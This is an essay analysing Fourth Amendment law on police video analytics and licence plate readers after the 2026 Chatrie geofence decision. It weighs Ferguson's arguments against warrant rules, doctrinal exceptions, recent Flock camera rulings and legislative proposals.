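The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* in 2026, a year after Ferguson's article came out. The case began in May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and surveillance footage suggested that he had been talking on a phone, so police obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to hand over location data for phones near the building around the time of the robbery.

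The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. Police chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including outside the 150-metre radius. They then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

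On June 29, 2026, the justices held 6–3 that police had conducted a search when they acquired his location data. Justice Kagan wrote for five of the six. The majority left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant had made the search reasonable.

Kagan reasoned that everything that had mattered in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly here. Location History was more precise than the phone company's records and averaged 720 readings a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter. It also let police reconstruct the past without deciding beforehand whom or where to watch. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that the Fourth Amendment has no exemption for brief surveillance. She pointed out that the agents in *Katz* had recorded only 18 minutes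 of conversation.

Justice Alito, in dissent, thought two hours of movements centred on a public place revealed far less than the records in *Carpenter*, and noted that most Google account holders managed without Location History. He also objected that the Court was ruling on an obsolete procedure, because Google had moved the data onto users' devices in 2025. Justice Barrett agreed with him that there had been no search. Justice Thomas joined only the part of the dissent arguing that the Court should not have decided the question.

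Ferguson's argument benefits most from what the *Chatrie* majority said about duration. He had relied on camera systems keeping data for weeks, because *Carpenter* covered only periods of seven days or more. If the reasoning in *Chatrie* extends to footage, police could not defend a query merely by saying it covered one afternoon.

The majority also came close to adopting Ferguson's unit of surveillance. It judged the two hours by the "all-encompassing database" from which police had selected them, and said that choosing a short period afterwards did not make the invasion smaller. Kerr now reads the law in much the same way. According to Stanford Law School's *In Lillick Chair Lecture, Orin Kerr Examines the Fourth Amendment Challenges Posed* (2026), he said that courts used to ask how much the government had learned, but that after the decision "what matters is the capability of long-term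 surveillance". He reads the decision this way even though he had supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), where he argued that obtaining the records was likely not a search of Chatrie's papers.

The majority added that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". Police therefore could not justify a broad camera system by pointing out that a particular alert had revealed only a gun. This is consistent with *Caballes*, where the justices relied on what a dog sniff can reveal, not on what that particular sniff found.

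It is less certain that the decision applies to cameras at all. Kagan compared Location History to a personal journal, which users consult and can edit, and grouped it with their emails and photographs. People don't think of a city's street footage as their own journal. I doubt this difference is decisive, because the phone company's records in *Carpenter* weren't a journal either and the Court still protected them. But it would matter to Justice Gorsuch, the sixth vote, who rejected the *Katz* test and found a search because the data was Chatrie's property. A pedestrian would struggle to claim ownership of footage on a police server.

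The majority's treatment of *Knotts* is a more serious problem for Ferguson. The justices set the case aside partly because beepers were rudimentary, which helps him, but also because the tracking had been "confined to public roads", a fact they called crucial to that decision. People carry phones indoors, and the data in this case showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital, whereas street cameras usually don't record inside buildings. Ferguson could answer that a camera outside the psychiatrist's office or the abortion clinic would record the same visits Kagan was worried about. The Supreme Court did not have to decide whether recording those visits, without tracking people indoors, would be a search.

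The majority also did not have to decide whether collecting the data was a search, because Google had collected it and the search took place when the police gained access. That reasoning fits a retrospective query well, but it does not establish Ferguson's claim that police are already searching when their own cameras record and label everyone who passes.

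## Warrants, exceptions and the drawing of limits

If a Fourth Amendment search occurs only when police look someone up in camera footage, they could comply by getting a warrant first. *Carpenter* applies the same rule to phone location records, which police may use if they have a warrant.

Ferguson thinks a warrant for video analytics would come too late. Before an officer can find one robber in a red shirt, the software must label everyone's clothing. A judge can decide whether the officer sees the results, but by then police have collected and sorted the movements of people nobody suspects. In *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, he compares this to putting GPS devices on every private car. A later warrant to read one device would not justify installing all the others.

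The comparison isn't exact, because the Court decided *Jones* on the ground that police had attached a GPS device to the car, and a street camera requires no physical contact. Ferguson's other comparison avoids this problem. He imagines police collecting every phone's location signals themselves, instead of asking a phone company for one customer's records. He admits, though, that the Court in *Carpenter* did not rule on that kind of collection.

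Ferguson thinks warrants fit the other police uses even less well. An officer on a virtual patrol is looking for something suspicious, so she has no probable cause when she starts. An alert goes off automatically, based on criteria that somebody may have written years earlier. But he is too quick to rule out warrants for alerts. Judges already authorise wiretaps, which record conversations that haven't happened yet. A judge could similarly approve an alert for one fugitive's face, or for trucks on a stretch of river where police had evidence of illegal dumping.

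Ferguson accepts that, under his argument, police may have to stop using BriefCam and similar software on citywide networks if they cannot get a warrant early enough and no exception applies.

### A warrant for the query

A less drastic rule would let police index the footage but require a warrant to search it. Detectives could still trace suspects backwards through the city, as they did in the Smollett case, once a judge had seen their evidence. An officer who looked up an ex-girlfriend would be breaking the law. But the index would still exist, and everyone in it would depend on the police obeying the rule and on later governments keeping it. Ferguson's rule removes that risk, but it also denies police the index even when they have strong evidence against a kidnapper and a judge would approve the search.

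A city could also choose an option between the two. It could store its footage unlabelled and start tracking on request, as ReXCam does, but only after a judge had approved and only on the cameras and hours named in the warrant. Ferguson says the software searches everyone "by design"; this design would limit the search to the selected footage, though the software would still examine bystanders there. Police would lose their instant results, but there would be no citywide index beforehand, which is most of what Ferguson objects to.

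Under either of these rules, police would have difficulty when they don't know whom they are looking for. A warrant has to be particular, and a search for an unknown man in a red shirt begins with everyone on the cameras, much as the geofence in *Chatrie* began with phones near the credit union. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*, reports that a federal judge in Mississippi has since relied on *Chatrie* to hold that warrants for "tower dumps" were unconstitutional general warrants. In a tower dump, police obtain the records of every phone that connected to a given tower.

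### Upholding the system without a warrant

A court could also decide that police may run these systems without a warrant. One basis would be "community caretaking", which covers some searches that police make to protect people or property rather than to investigate a crime. Ferguson replies that police plainly do use Real-Time Crime Centers to investigate crime. He also thinks the argument gets the Fourth Amendment backwards, because police would need less justification to watch a whole city of innocent people than to watch one suspect.

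A Texas case shows how a caring purpose can accompany very broad surveillance. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) recounts that authorities there searched 83,000 plate readers across the country in May 2025 for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that he wanted to get her to a hospital. If she was in that much danger, police did not need a caretaking theory, because they may search without a warrant in an emergency. An emergency justifies one urgent query, but it does not justify keeping a permanent record of everyone's movements.

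The "special needs" doctrine is a closer fit. It allows some searches without suspicion when their purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement. Courts weigh the government's interest against the loss of privacy and ask whether the search is effective. Ferguson's example is the bag search at the Super Bowl, where guards can search every fan because the danger is serious, the intrusion is small and the search deters people from bringing weapons.

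Ferguson answers that crime centres exist to investigate crime and that being tracked through a city is a much greater intrusion than having a bag opened. Those are good replies. He adds that the cameras are ineffective because almost everyone they record is innocent, but almost all the fans at the Super Bowl are innocent too. He could have emphasised more that a fan can stay at home and that the guard doesn't keep a searchable list of what was in her bag.

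Ferguson thinks a court would be more tempted to skip these doctrines and ask whether the whole system is reasonable, but that this could also count against the police. The Fourth Amendment was a response to general warrants, which let British officials search without naming a particular suspect or place. In *Digital Rummaging* (2024), he draws on the same history to argue that courts should protect people's data from police rummaging, just as the founders wanted their homes protected from officials' searches. On this view, labelling everyone on a city's cameras is unreasonable because police have no reason to suspect any of them.

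The founding-era history supports Ferguson's objection that the system is indiscriminate. It gives less support for protecting the street at all, because the officials the founders resented were searching private houses and papers. Ferguson also argues that alerts are unreasonable because programmers base them on other people's past behaviour, not on anything the person in view has done. That argument would also rule out ordinary police suspicion. An experienced officer learns what a burglary looks like from other burglaries, and few people would call her suspicion of a man climbing through a window too general for that reason.

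### The first rulings on Flock cameras

Litigation over automated licence plate readers (ALPRs), most of it about Flock's, has come closest to testing Ferguson's theory so far. These cameras raise the same basic problem of a searchable record of everyone who passes, but they usually store much less detail. A plate record places a car at one spot at one moment. A fully indexed video network can also show the driver getting out, what she is wearing, whom she meets and which door she goes through. It also records pedestrians.

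The plate record is, however, more powerful than video footage in two respects. It leads directly to a registered owner, whereas a red shirt does not identify a particular person. A plate search can also cover many states, not just the one city that a city's video network covers.

Until October 2026, the police had won almost all of these cases. One of the more important was *United States v. Porter*, which the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided in March. An officer in Gautier, Mississippi, received an alert that a camera had recorded a car linked to Elijah Porter, who was wanted for aggravated assault. The officer stopped the car and found a pistol with a switch that made it fully automatic. The judges held that the cameras were more like the beeper in *Knotts* than the phone records in *Carpenter*. The town had about ten cameras at most,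 and the officer had failed to find Porter after earlier alerts. The judges conceded that the system let police look into the past, but thought it revealed far less than phone data.

The main decision against the police is *United States v. Kyle*. In May 2026 a Tulsa County deputy, Freddie Alaniz, noticed that Melisa Kyle's car had a California plate and looked it up in Flock's national database. The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states over one month. After stopping Kyle, he searched the database again, questioned her about her travels and searched the car, where he found methamphetamine. Smalley writes that Alaniz had seen her change lanes without signalling. But according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), he had not seen any violation when he typed "traffic violation" as a reason for the database search.

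On October 1, Judge Sara Hill suppressed the drugs, ruling that Alaniz had needed a warrant. Relying heavily on *Chatrie*, she objected that police could "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts over an extended period of time". She accepted that plate readers reveal less than phones do. Kyle's car had appeared fewer than two times a day on average, far less often than Carpenter's phone. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* draws a similar contrast with phone records. But Alaniz had learned enough about a stranger's travels from the scattered sightings of her car to search it.

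Ferguson told Smalley that Hill had treated the cameras as a tracking system, "not just a fancy camera that catches numbers and letters". Her approach fits his view of the unit of surveillance, but the ruling is narrower than he wants. Hill described the collection as dragnet surveillance but found only the deputy's search of the database unlawful. Police could satisfy her ruling by getting a warrant for a long query, and Flock could go on recording every car.

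In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning when ruling in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis thought a plate reader gave only a "snapshot", because it records a car only when the car passes it. Hill had warned that the network might grow until it resembled drones following every car in a city. Lewis answered that a court must rule on present facts and not guess what Flock might do later, a principle a judge had stated in a 2024 Virginia case.

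His answer is sensible for a plate reader on a highway, but it would be weaker for a city with thousands of linked video cameras, where part of the future that Lewis declined to consider already exists. In January 2026, the judge in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, a lawsuit by Virginia drivers, ruled for the city but agreed that the balance "could conceivably tip the other way" as cameras multiply and improve. The drivers have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which ruled against Baltimore's surveillance plane.

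Another appeal may produce a ruling first. Police used Flock to compile what they called a "pattern of life" that connected Charles Brownlee to five armed robberies around Dallas and Fort Worth, and he was sentenced to 60 years. His lawyers asked the Fifth Circuit on October 5 to throw out the conviction (Runnels, 2026, *Texas robbery conviction challenged over Flock camera search*). The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

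Brownlee has to overcome *Porter*, and his stronger argument may be that the facts differ. Porter's case involved an alert from one of about ten cameras, whereas Texas has an estimated 13,000 Flock cameras and police used them to reconstruct Brownlee's habits. He could also argue that *Chatrie* changed the law, but the Fifth Circuit had already held in 2024 that geofence data was protected, and the *Porter* judges still thought plate readers were different.

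Matthew Tokson, the law professor whose list of factors differs from Ferguson's, argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent federal and state decisions indicate the cameras are unconstitutional. His view is more optimistic than the record supports. In October, *Reason* described the challenges as almost uniformly unsuccessful and noted that a California judge had dismissed a suit against San Jose's cameras the day after Hill's ruling. The Alabama decision came two weeks after Tokson's article.

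### How many cameras?

Ferguson has good reason to limit his thesis to large networks, because a single camera with analytics in a car park can't follow anyone across a city. But it is hard to say how large a network must be for the thesis to apply.

In an October 2026 lecture, Orin Kerr objected that a rule based on the number of cameras would encourage police to stay just under the limit, according to Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*. It also isn't obvious which cameras to count, since a small town may own ten but be able to search thousands belonging to other departments.

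Kerr was also sceptical of a rule that treated combining data from different cameras as a search. He argued that detectives have always connected pieces of information, which people used to consider good police work, and that it would be hard to say at which piece this became unconstitutional. He concluded that the only coherent positions are that using the cameras is always a search or that it never is on public roads. He said most people will want something in between, but judges will find any middle rule uncomfortable and will divide "sharply, running towards the extremes".

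Ferguson's seven factors are harder to evade than a fixed number, but they are also harder to apply, which is a serious problem for his approach. A police chief could not use them to work out whether buying another fifty cameras would cross the line. But treating every use as a search would have required the officer in Gautier to get a warrant to learn that a wanted man had just driven past, and treating no use as a search would let police reconstruct a month of anyone's movements for no reason.

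The early rulings also look less extreme than Kerr's prediction. The *Porter* judges relied on the small number of cameras, the Norfolk judge left room for a different answer, and Hill was concerned with records covering an extended period. These are all middle positions, but Kerr was predicting where courts will eventually end up and might say they haven't had time to get there.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, Tokson gives courts a different reason to worry about large systems, arguing that judges should consider how AI surveillance concentrates power as well as how much privacy it takes away. A government that wants to follow every protester on foot needs many officers, some of whom may refuse or talk to the press, but with software it needs very few. Matthew Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026), in *The Law Can’t Keep Up With Flock’s AI Surveillance*,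 imagine a woman driving to a peaceful protest in Chicago when a plate reader picks out the pro-immigration slogan on her bumper sticker and sends an alert. The driver behind her could read the same slogan, so a theory based on secrecy has trouble explaining what is wrong, but Tokson's theory explains it easily because it also considers the government's power.

It doesn't give judges a threshold number of cameras, however, and a judge deciding whether to suppress drug evidence would find it awkward to estimate the risk of authoritarianism. Tokson's suggestions about reasonableness are easier to use. He would have courts ask whether a human is involved in enforcement and whether civilians have meaningful oversight of the program. A court could then treat two identical camera networks differently if an outside body checked how police used only one of them.

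### What Ferguson wants from lawmakers

Legislators can pick an exact limit and change it later, while a judge who says that footage becomes protected after eight days has to explain why not seven. Ferguson writes that it would be "easier and preferable" for lawmakers to settle these questions before police start using the systems. He turns to the Constitution because they mostly haven't. In 2025, he found no federal or state law governing video analytics in general, although some places had rules for facial recognition or plate readers. He also found no statute or local ordinance regulating Real-Time Crime Centers, which left the rules to police departments.

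Ferguson proposes judging such laws by the "tyrant test", which he set out in a 2021 article, *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*. Under this test, lawmakers should assume that a tyrant will one day control the technology and ask whether the limits would still hold. In his book *Your Data Will Be Used Against You* (2026), he extends the same worry about government power to the data people generate with their own phones, cars and household devices.

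A departmental policy fails the test because whoever runs the department can rewrite it. A warrant requirement does better, but only while judges remain independent. A law requiring police to delete footage within days may be the strongest protection, since no later government could search the deleted footage. It would also hinder police the most, because they often learn about a crime or identify a suspect weeks after it happened.

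So far, the public has been angry mainly about plate readers. Tokson counts more than 80 cities that have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for them, after reports that, among other things, officers had used the systems to stalk women. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the subject in autumn 2026. Dropping a vendor does not necessarily limit surveillance, however. Stanford University, which had 19 Flock cameras on its campus, responded to the controversy by switching to another company's plate readers, though with a narrower service.

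Ferguson worries more about systems that join many sources than about any one device. In his article, he treats the merging of cameras, plate readers and other sensors into one police system as a danger separate from video analytics. A law that covered only plate readers would not address that danger. Police who could no longer search for a woman's plate could still search the video network for a blue hatchback with a dented door, and then for the woman in the green coat who got out of it.
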